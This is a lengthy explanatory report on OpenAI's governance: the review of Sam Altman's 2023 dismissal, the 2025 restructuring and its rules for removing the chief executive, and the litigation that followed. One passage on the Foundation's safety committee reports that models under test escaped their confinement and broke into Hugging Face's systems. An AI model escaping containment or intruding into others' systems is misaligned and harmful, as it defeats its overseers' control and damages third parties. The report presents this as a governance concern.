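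Taylor and Summers were reasonably independent by the usual measures, since they had taken no part in the dismissal and neither worked for Altman. However, Altman had proposed both of them for the board, and a finding that he should never have come back would have cast doubt on the deal that gave them their seats. Delaware judges consider more than financial ties when they assess independence. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, two Stanford professors investigated directors who had ties to Stanford, and the Court of Chancery refused to accept the professors as independent, although nobody had shown that they were dishonest. Taylor and Summers had no tie quite like that to Altman, but they would have had to persuade a court that how they joined the board had not affected their judgment.

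OpenAI described a broad review, in which WilmerHale evaluated the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board and others that the firm identified itself. If so, the lawyers must have considered at least some of the allegations about candor, and either reached no conclusion or reached one that the committee did not publish. The New Yorker described a much narrower review. In Zvi's paraphrase, Altman got Taylor and Summers to concentrate on specific claims of possible crimes and to look for a way to "acquit" him. Zvi goes too far in calling the investigation "mostly fake", because lawyers putting on a show for Altman would probably not have concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion. They could still have done honest work on a question that was too narrow.

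The investigation's best feature was probably its access to witnesses. Former directors cooperated, and Taylor and Summers later wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given ample input. The four directors had apparently never consulted Kwon or the others whose evidence could have tested Sutskever's memo, but WilmerHale could. However, it could not compel anyone to cooperate, and OpenAI stated only that "many" employees did. Almost all of those employees had signed a letter demanding the chief executive's return, and he was back in charge of their careers when they described him to WilmerHale. Anyone with something damaging to report had good reason to keep quiet unless WilmerHale could promise confidentiality.

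### Whether anyone wrote a report

According to the New Yorker, WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and never produced a written report. OODA Loop reported in March 2024 that the lawyers had "submitted their report", but this may be shorthand. OpenAI's wording is consistent with the New Yorker's account, since it said WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and referred throughout to findings, never to a report.

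In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's past work on long public reports about the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because those were listed companies that had collapsed or were close to it, and regulators and thousands of shareholders were demanding an explanation. OpenAI was private and had no general duty to publish. But the committee could still have had a full written report and kept it confidential.

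A board can have a legitimate legal reason to avoid a written report. Opponents in a lawsuit will ask for it, and Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the announcement. Confidentiality is also easy to lose. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), a committee at the chipmaker Maxim had presented its findings on the backdating of stock options to the board. Because directors accused of wrongdoing attended with their own lawyers, the Court of Chancery held that the committee had given up the privilege protecting its communications with its lawyers. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised Taylor and Summers to write little down and tell few people, especially with Altman about to rejoin the board.

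That caution causes a problem when the inquiry concerns a chief executive's honesty. Later directors have to rely on the memories of the people who attended the briefings, and they cannot see which allegations the lawyers tested or how the lawyers weighed conflicting accounts. If the committee misunderstood or softened a conclusion, nobody can easily find out.

It is also unclear who heard the briefings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received them. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie". In its summary, OpenAI mentions briefings only to the committee, Taylor and Summers.

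The anonymous accusation is very strong, and readers cannot assess the person who made it. Altman stated only his belief, and he could have been honestly mistaken about meetings he presumably did not attend. Board minutes or WilmerHale's billing records would settle the point. If the newer directors heard nothing from WilmerHale, they could still lawfully rely on their two colleagues, because section 141(e) protects good-faith reliance on a board committee. But they would then be supervising Altman without knowing in any detail why their predecessors had stopped believing him.

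Summers, one of those two colleagues, resigned in November 2025 after a congressional committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025). His departure, which was unrelated to the review, left Taylor as the only director OpenAI had publicly identified as having heard the briefings.

### What it would be worth in court

The summary would be poor evidence at a trial about Altman's honesty. It is OpenAI's account of what lawyers concluded from what unnamed witnesses told them, so it contains several layers of hearsay, and nobody could cross-examine a written summary.

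It would be more useful against OpenAI. Courts generally let one side use the other's own published statements against it. If OpenAI ever accused the four directors of exceeding their powers, the directors could point out that OpenAI announced the opposite in March 2024. The findings in the old directors' favor are more believable than the rest because the people who released them had just reversed those directors' decision and gained little by defending it. Even if they wanted to avoid a public fight with their predecessors, they could have done so by leaving the subject out.

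Most of the specific evidence about candor reached the public through Musk's lawsuit instead. Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reports that a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to hand over documents about the dismissal because they were relevant to Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust. At Sutskever's deposition that October, his lawyer objected that the board's process was irrelevant to the case. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the magistrate had already ruled the events of November 2023 relevant, and continued questioning him. Sutskever's testimony covers matters on which OpenAI had published nothing, including who told him what and how little of it he had checked.

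### The exchange in The Economist

Toner waited until the investigation had closed before giving her first long interview about the dismissal. It came out on 28 May 2024, the same week as her article with McCauley in The Economist. Much of the article argued for regulating AI companies, but it also made serious accusations against Altman, including that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (quoted in The Decoder). Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify WilmerHale's conclusions and had not released the investigation report, which they evidently assumed existed.

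Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. "We do not accept the claims," they wrote, as quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*. They pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first act was to commission an outside review. They relied heavily on the review's finding that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal, which Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) focused on. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024) reports.

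Their impression of him deserves some weight, since they had worked with him for six months and Summers in particular had a reputation to protect. But it is based on the period after the dismissal, when Altman knew the directors were watching him closely, so it is weak evidence of what he told a different board in 2022 and 2023.

Taylor and Summers also overstated the safety finding. WilmerHale had found that safety concerns did not lead the old directors to act. In their reply, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". That sounds like a judgment on whether OpenAI had a safety problem serious enough to require a new chief executive, but the original finding was about the directors' motives. WilmerHale may have reached the broader conclusion in its briefings, but it does not appear in the passage that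 Taylor and Summers quoted in support.

The reply also mostly failed to address candor. Toner's central charge was that Altman had not been honest with the board, but the finding quoted in the reply rules out only statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause, not statements to the board. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, doubted that the reply was written in good faith (Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*). He thought the former directors had wanted to preserve the company all along, because they brought Altman back when OpenAI would otherwise have fallen apart.

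Toner and McCauley had raised safety themselves. Their article was about whether companies developing AI can govern themselves, and Toner had said in her interview that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. As their successors, Taylor and Summers were bound to respond on safety, but they could also have addressed candor by stating whether WilmerHale had examined the incidents Toner described and what it had concluded.

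### Altman's return to the board

OpenAI announced the outcome of the review together with a new board. Altman regained his seat, though Brockman did not, and three new directors joined. OpenAI (2024) published their biographies:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation and the University of California, San Francisco. Nadella had favored her in November.
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony who had earlier represented President Clinton as a trial lawyer.
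- Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and previously head of the Facebook app.

The three appointments brought the board to seven members, so Altman would need three other votes to control it. All three new directors had run or advised large organizations, and Seligman knew how to question executives. But in November Taylor had promised directors whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy", and none of the three biographies includes work on AI safety. OpenAI described the appointments as a first step and soon added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

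The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created new committees, including one on mission and strategy. The hotline addresses a problem from 2023, when Sutskever feared his memo would leak. The announcement does not mention any rule about what the chief executive must report to the board, such as product launches or the results of safety reviews. The guidelines may contain such a rule, but without one, the board could again learn of a product launch from Twitter, as the previous board did with ChatGPT.

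Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained about "people with an agenda" who had leaked information to harm the company. He also apologized for a dispute with a former board member, presumably Toner, that he said he could have handled "with more grace and care", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention that dispute, although the former directors regarded Altman's part in it as one of the clearest examples of what was wrong.

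### Whether the review suited its outcome

The committee had little freedom to reach any other result. If WilmerHale had reported in January 2024 that Altman lied to directors, Taylor and Summers would have had to either keep a chief executive they knew to be dishonest or dismiss him again and risk the same revolt. They avoided that choice with a vague finding about trust. The lack of a written report also helped them, since a detailed account of each incident might have leaked or reached Musk's lawyers. On his return, Altman had also written that he looked forward to "working closely" with the three directors on their tasks, one of which was the independent review. That was an odd thing for the subject of an inquiry to write, though he may have meant the other tasks.

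OpenAI maintains that the review was independent and thorough. WilmerHale, an outside firm, had "the resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review" and read tens of thousands of documents. The committee then recommended that the board endorse Altman's return, and the board agreed unanimously.

The board's unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the board consisted of the two committee members and D'Angelo unless the new directors had already taken their seats. But D'Angelo's agreement is probably the best evidence on OpenAI's side. He had read Sutskever's memo, questioned Altman about the Startup Fund and voted to dismiss him, so he did not depend on anyone's summary. He could have dissented or resigned. He may have changed his mind about the evidence, or he may still have believed it but thought a second dismissal would do more harm than good. He has not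 publicly explained why he agreed.

None of this shows that Taylor and Summers told WilmerHale what to find. It does mean that the result everyone at OpenAI needed was the one least likely to prompt hard questions from inside the company. A written report would have been the obvious way to reassure outsiders. Many current and former employees told the New Yorker that the lack of disclosure had shocked them, and some board members said that doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation". A second set of investigators would have sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever, which WilmerHale lacked.

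## How the rules for dismissing the chief executive changed in 2025

Dismissing Altman now would probably take six votes from the eight outside directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that has run OpenAI's business since October 2025, so any three of them could keep him in office. The charity above that company, now called the OpenAI Foundation, could overcome their opposition by replacing some of the company's directors. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so going through the Foundation would gain his opponents only one extra vote.

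### Two boards instead of one

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI ended that arrangement on 28 October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. Altman is chief executive of the PBC, so its board now has the power to dismiss him.

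The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation held 26% of the PBC after the reorganization. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell that entire stake and still control the PBC's board.

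The Foundation cannot use its shares to dismiss Altman directly. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove a company's officers, because that decision belongs to the board. To remove him, the Foundation has to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them.

Until July 2026 the Foundation had eight directors. All of them also sat on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI then added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Both joined both boards. If nobody has joined or left since, the Foundation has ten directors and the PBC nine, and Altman is the only employee among them. D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to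 dismiss him in 2023.

### What the two-thirds rule requires

Under bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive reportedly requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors. The source is Drecksler, editor of the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, who briefly summarized an analysis by Schizer that became public on 10 May 2026, three days after Schizer testified. The rule does not appear in Piedmont Exedra's account of the testimony or in California's memorandum, so anyone relying on it should check the bylaws.

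One of Drecksler's figures also conflicts with the rule as he describes it. He writes that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to stay in office. The PBC had six nonemployee directors in May 2026, so a two-thirds vote to dismiss Altman would have taken four of them, and he would have needed three on his side to prevent it. Two would have been enough only if Altman could vote too, because dismissal would then have taken five of seven votes.

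Delaware law gives some support to the version in which Altman votes. Section 141(d) of the state's corporation statute lets a company give its directors unequal voting power, but only through its certificate of incorporation, so a bylaw alone may not be able to take away Altman's vote.

The difference stopped mattering in July, when the board grew to eight nonemployee directors and Altman. Two-thirds of the eight, rounded up, is six. If Altman also votes, two-thirds of nine is still six, and because he would presumably vote against his own removal, all six votes would have to come from the other eight directors.

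| Board | Who votes | Votes to dismiss | Other directors Altman needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, November 2023 | All six directors, simple majority | 4 | 2 |
| PBC, May 2026 | Six nonemployee directors, two-thirds | 4 | 3 |
| PBC, since July 2026 | Eight nonemployee directors, two-thirds | 6 | 3 |
| Foundation today, if the 2023 rule still applied | All ten directors, simple majority | 6 | 4 |

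The two-thirds requirement protects Altman less than it appears to, because he seems to lose his own vote under it. In 2023, he needed the support of two of the other five directors (40%) to keep his job. He now needs three of eight (about 38%). The fairest comparison is probably with the old rule applied to today's larger board, where he would need four allies instead of three.

The board of November 2023 could also have dismissed Altman under the new rule. Its only nonemployee directors were D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, and two of their votes would have been enough, without Sutskever's. Even if all six directors had voted, the four who supported dismissal would have made up exactly two-thirds of the board.

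The size of the board is the larger obstacle. In 2023 a director who had lost faith in the chief executive had to convince three colleagues, whereas an outside director of the PBC now has to convince five. Of the colleagues who might be convinced, all except D'Angelo joined after the settlement that brought Altman back.

### Going through the Foundation

The number of Foundation directors needed to remove a PBC director is not public. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter against the original restructuring plan, refers only to "a board vote". Delaware's default rule, which the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws followed, requires a majority of the directors present at a meeting, which would be six if all ten attended.

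Suppose that five of the PBC's eight outside directors want to remove Altman. They are one vote short of the two-thirds they need on the PBC's board. On the Foundation's board, where Kolter also has a vote, his support would give them a majority of six out of ten. They could use it to remove one of their three opponents from the PBC's board, leaving seven outside directors. Their five votes would then be more than two-thirds. If only four of the eight wanted to remove him, they would fail even with Kolter's support, because five of ten is not a majority.

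The route would become more useful if fewer people sat on both boards. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that, within a year of the reorganization, at least one more existing nonprofit director would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not named that director by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and the deadline was 28 October.

If one of the outside directors gave up a PBC seat to meet this condition, five of the remaining seven could dismiss Altman directly. Four could also do it with the help of the two directors who sat only on the Foundation's board. These six would have enough of the Foundation's ten votes to remove an opponent from the PBC's board. The four would then be two-thirds of the six outside directors left there, enough to dismiss Altman.

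Altman is a director of the Foundation, so an open vote there would warn him. The 2023 directors avoided this by using their powers as members, and their successors may still be able to do the same. If the Foundation's directors are still its only members, Kolter and five allies on the PBC's board could proceed as follows.

1. The six sign a members' consent that removes the other four directors, including Altman, from the Foundation's board.
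2. As the whole of the Foundation's board, they sign a unanimous consent that uses the Class N shares to remove the same four people from the PBC's board.
3. The five who remain on the PBC's board sign a unanimous consent that dismisses Altman as chief executive. Five of five satisfies the two-thirds rule.

In 2023, removing Altman took two documents and four directors who trusted one another. This route would take three documents and six people, and it would also remove three outside directors who may have done nothing worse than disagree. A court would closely examine whether that was fair. But unless OpenAI has blocked this route in rules that are not public, the two-thirds requirement protects Altman only as long as the Foundation does not change the PBC's board.

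### What investors can do

Investors had no vote in 2023, but they now have limited power over directors. Fried and Reiter explain that holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove PBC directors, but no more than a third of the board (three people on a board of nine) in any twelve months.

If six outside directors were preparing to dismiss Altman, investors who wanted to keep him could remove three of them. Dismissal would then require the votes of four of the five remaining outside directors, and only three of those five would favor it.

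Fried and Reiter think the investors' power to remove directors has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately replace anyone they remove. Not For Private Gain takes it more seriously, since investors could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. If votes follow shares, the percentages OpenAI gave in 2025 would let Microsoft block a removal by itself but not remove a director alone. Microsoft owned 27% of the PBC, more than a third of the 74% that the Foundation did not own, so the other investors could not reach the required two-thirds without it. Microsoft would need the holders of nearly half of the other investors' shares to join it. That would be difficult to arrange over a weekend, so the power probably matters more as a long-term threat to directors than in a crisis like the one in 2023.

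### What the attorneys general required

California and Delaware allowed the reorganization in return for about twenty commitments, which are nearly the same in both states. California's memorandum does not specify what vote is needed to dismiss the chief executive, but several of its conditions affect how directors could use their power to do so.

The most important change is in the reasons directors may consider when deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, the directors owed their duties to the charity and its purpose on every issue. Now the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not investors' financial interests. On all other issues, they balance the mission against investors' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

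A board today would therefore have to decide whether dismissing the chief executive was a safety matter. If he had misreported whether a model passed a safety review, the directors could treat his removal as one. They would then have to ignore its effect on the share price, except to the extent that a collapse would harm the mission. If he had failed to disclose his control of a venture fund, they would probably have to consider investors' interests.

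The 2023 dismissal would be hard to classify under the 2025 rules. Three of the incidents McCauley confirmed involved safety reviews, but WilmerHale found that product safety concerns did not motivate the board. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the categories, as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026.

On matters other than safety, the duty to balance should not worry directors much. By statute, a PBC director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Fried and Reiter calculate that directors could give profit a weight of only 20% and the other two interests 40% each. The requirement to be informed might cause more trouble, since a board that again failed to interview obvious witnesses would invite the argument that its decision was not informed.

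The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee gives directors an option between tolerating a chief executive and dismissing him. It can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. This access would have helped the outside directors of 2023 when they were unsure which GPT-4 features had passed review.

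Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two releases and had met no resistance. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to the break-in. The committee's right to receive what the PBC's board receives would be of little help if management had not told that board either.

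OpenAI also agreed that most PBC directors would be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. According to Drecksler, the two-thirds rule counts nonemployee directors, whether or not they are independent. A director whose company depends on OpenAI could therefore be one of the three who block the chief executive's dismissal.

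The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Dismissing a chief executive or removing a director does not require this notice, so the Foundation could still act overnight. OpenAI would probably not have to give notice to raise the two-thirds vote that directors need to dismiss an executive either, because the Class N rights that the attorneys general protected include choosing directors but not dismissing officers.

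### Protection against haste, or for the executive

Supporters of a high threshold can cite the 2023 removal, when four directors acted on evidence they had only partly checked and one of them changed sides within three days. If six directors have to agree, it is more likely that one of them will ask what the staff will do, and the plan will be harder to keep secret.

Fried and Reiter make the broader argument for restraining such boards, although their paper is about directors whom investors cannot replace, not about this rule. Based on what happened at Ben & Jerry's, they worry that such directors will do too much, whereas critics usually worry that they will do too little to resist commercial pressure.

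When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli distributor's license. Boycotts, divestment by American states and years of litigation followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the distributor to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. In what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

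Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and Murati and Sutskever, whom they describe as among the more safety-minded, eventually left to start competitors. This part of the comparison is weaker, because the Ben & Jerry's board wanted to end sales in Israel and failed, whereas OpenAI's directors said they wanted a chief executive they could believe and denied trying to slow the work down. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that people's real motives are hard to know. But the directors did lose most of their ability to supervise Altman, which they had set out to protect.

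Fried and Reiter think the 2025 reorganization left this risk in place, because the same self-appointed directors still control the business. A two-thirds rule requires more of these directors to agree, but investors still cannot replace them all. Fried and Reiter prefer the arrangement at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the mission's guardians. They concede that this makes the guardians less able to protect the public, and they do not claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's directors insulated from investors.

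The argument against the threshold is based on the charity's need to supervise the business. Under the reported rule, five of the PBC's eight outside directors could conclude that the chief executive was not advancing the mission and still be unable to dismiss him. They would then have to keep supervising someone whose reports they no longer believed, which could be worse for the charity than either keeping a trusted executive or removing a distrusted one.

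Drecksler adds that only slightly more than a third of large American companies still had supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organizations regard them as a way to entrench management. But such rules usually govern shareholder votes on mergers or charter changes. Few companies require a supermajority of the board to dismiss a chief executive, so OpenAI's rule is more unusual than the statistic suggests.

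A high voting threshold is also a poor way to prevent hasty dismissals, because six directors can fail to interview a witness as easily as four. OpenAI could have kept a simple majority and required either an outside investigation or a chance for the executive to respond before any dismissal took effect. Either requirement would have addressed the faults WilmerHale identified without letting a minority of directors block a dismissal.

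The overlap between the boards probably protects Altman more than the threshold does. Not For Private Gain argues that if directors who serve on both boards are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over the PBC's board becomes "effectively meaningless". Fried and Reiter conclude from the same overlap that the charity's directors still run everything. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ in practice only over what these directors would do under pressure. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees "little chance of another dramatic termination" because the new directors are pressing for investor returns. If she is right, a simple majority would be nearly as hard to get as two-thirds.

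OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers over the PBC's board. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not amended the PBC's certificate of incorporation. If a listing required OpenAI to weaken the Class N shares, California's attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to the change.

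## Who could have challenged the dismissal or the reinstatement

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's board acted lawfully in dismissing or reinstating Altman, because nobody sued over either decision. Altman and Brockman could have challenged the dismissal, but they had their jobs back within five days. The people with the clearest right to challenge the reinstatement had agreed to it or owed their board seats to it. That left the attorneys general of Delaware and California, neither of whom has publicly challenged either decision. Musk's lawsuit, which reached a jury in 2026, was about OpenAI's turn toward profit.

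To sue, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Shareholders can usually sue on behalf of an ordinary company whose directors have harmed it. A charity has no shareholders, and courts do not give standing to everyone it is meant to help, which in OpenAI's case would be all of humanity. The right to sue therefore belongs to a few insiders, the state and, in some places, donors.

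### Altman and Brockman

Altman and Brockman could both have sued under Section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets a director, or an officer whose right to the office is in dispute, ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds the office. The court usually decides such cases within weeks or months and does not award damages in them. Altman's best argument would have been that his dismissal lacked his and Brockman's signatures. If the four directors dismissed him by written consent while both men were still on the board, the dismissal was void.

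After Sutskever changed sides, a ruling that Altman and Brockman had never left the board would have restored a board of six, split three to three, and the outside directors could not have dismissed Altman again. But the employees' letter and Microsoft's job offers secured his return faster than a court could have. Once he was chief executive again, a judge had no live dispute to decide.

Altman might also have sued for defamation, since the board had said publicly that he was not consistently candid. As a public figure, he would have had to prove that the directors knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. He would also have had to answer questions under oath about each incident. California allows one year to bring such a claim, and he did not sue within that time.

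### The directors who left

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever could have challenged the reinstatement while they still held office. California has let a charity's directors sue their colleagues since *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which a minority of a college's trustees tried to stop the majority from turning it into an ordinary medical school. In *Turner v. Victoria*, decided three months before Altman's dismissal, the state's Supreme Court held that losing their seats does not by itself end directors' standing to continue a suit. Toner could therefore have sued on her last day as a director and continued the suit afterward, if the court applied California's rules to a Delaware charity.

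Delaware's own rule is more restrictive. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), its Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on a company's behalf, largely because the stockholders could do so. OpenAI's directors could have responded that they were also its members, the closest equivalent it had to stockholders.

The bigger difficulty for the three departing directors was that they had accepted the deal. A court would be reluctant to help directors who voted for a settlement, or resigned to make it possible, and then asked to have it undone. They could have argued that the employees' threats to quit put them under pressure, but employees are generally free to make such threats. None of the three sued. After they left, the only members were Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and any suit they brought would have challenged the agreement that put them in charge.

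### Employees

Because the directors owed their duties to the charity, employees had no claim against the board over the chief executive's removal or his return. Employees with equity were in much the same position as investors.

In April 2025, twelve former employees tried a more limited route, asking the judge in Musk's case to accept a brief arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Such a brief does not make its signers parties to the case, and this one was about the planned restructuring.

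### Investors

Reuters reported on 20 November 2023 that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Their most promising claim would have been based on the four directors' control of OpenAI GP, the company that managed the businesses. In a 1991 case about the partnership USACafes, the Court of Chancery held that people who control a partnership's manager owe duties to the partnership and its investors, above all not to use that control to enrich themselves.

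No one has shown that any of the four directors profited from the dismissal. Delaware lets investors in a partnership or limited liability company give up most fiduciary protection by contract, and OpenAI's investors had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of profit. They could not waive the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, but courts use that covenant to fill gaps the parties did not foresee, and these parties had plainly foreseen a board that put the mission first at investors' expense.

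An investor could have argued more narrowly that the directors were settling a quarrel with Altman rather than serving the mission. The agreements would then have protected the directors less. But the investor would have had to prove bad faith, and the directors had consistently explained the dismissal as a matter of supervision, which would have been a good defense.

Microsoft had the most to lose. In January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion in return for rights to as much as $60 billion, a limit that would rise by 20% a year from 2025. These figures come from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026). Nothing in the published terms gave Microsoft a say in who ran OpenAI, and offering Altman a job was quicker than suing. No investor went to court, and investors would have struggled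 to show any loss because the employees' share sale later went ahead.

### Donors

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He had left the board in 2018, so the judge held that he could sue only if he had an interest in the charity's assets. He claimed such an interest as the settlor of a charitable trust, the person who gave the money and set the purpose OpenAI had to use it for.

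OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing in part that Musk lacked standing. Its lawyers said that a donor has no special right to police a charity. They added that Musk had given through Y Combinator's charitable arm and donor-advised funds, which legally owned the money before passing it on.

She rejected both arguments. California's courts had already let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in chest surgery that the university failed to fill as promised. The third edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, also lists settlors among those who can enforce a charitable trust. The policy behind her reasoning, which FindLaw reproduces at length, is that attorneys general cannot watch every charity and donors can supplement their work.

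Her ruling helps donors who want to enforce the terms of a gift, but it would have helped much less in a case about Altman's job. No donor has publicly claimed to have given money on condition that he stay or go, so a donor would have had to argue that the dismissal or the reinstatement betrayed the charitable purpose itself, which was broad enough to permit either. The ruling also applied California law, which a Delaware court deciding who should run a Delaware charity would not have to follow.

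### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case and sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. Fortune (2025) explains that Musk had no standing without a trust, but that the judge was inclined to stop the charity from losing control of the business if there was one. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, doubted that there was a trust. She told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract can no more control a charity's choices than a parent can control a grown child's career.

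The judge divided the case into phases, and only part of the first phase reached a jury. OpenAI had also countersued, accusing Musk of harassment and a sham bid to buy the company. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that in August 2025 she allowed the counterclaims to continue and threw out two of Musk's racketeering claims.

| Musk's claim | Against | Outcome |
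|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Tried in 2026; out of time |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Tried in 2026; out of time |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Dismissed with the two claims above |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Survived the January 2026 ruling; not tried |
| Interference with contract, unjust enrichment | Microsoft | Rejected in January 2026 |

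Musk argued in his two main claims that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity he paid for, moved its staff and technology into a for-profit business, and grown rich from it. He made no claim that the board had wrongly dismissed or reinstated Altman. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited the November 2023 dismissal, and Microsoft's part in reversing it, as evidence that the two men were dishonest and no longer serving the mission. The lawyers also used these events to attack Altman as a witness. In his closing argument, Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win if they did not believe Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

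Fortune (2026) explained before the trial that the jury was advisory, so its verdict would not bind the judge. The trial began on 27 April, and on 18 May all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that they needed to answer only two of the eight questions on the form. MLex also describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI did not breach the trust, but the jurors did not reach that question because they had already found the suit late.

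The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's verdict, and promised a short written ruling. Her decision also ended the second stage of the trial, on remedies. Musk had wanted the court to undo the 2025 reorganization and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up gains that his expert estimated at $79 billion to $135 billion, according to Compass Lexecon.

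Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. This was the closest anyone came to having a court revisit Altman's return. But the judge would have considered removal only as a remedy for taking the charity's assets, and she never reached that question.

The verdict did not decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman or to take him back. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he was late only if his claim arose before August 2021. A claim about the dismissal would have been in time, because the dismissal happened less than nine months before he filed.

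Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, the court had not announced a decision, and press reports differed on whether he had filed an appeal or only promised to. An appeal would be difficult because whether Musk knew enough to sue earlier is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings.

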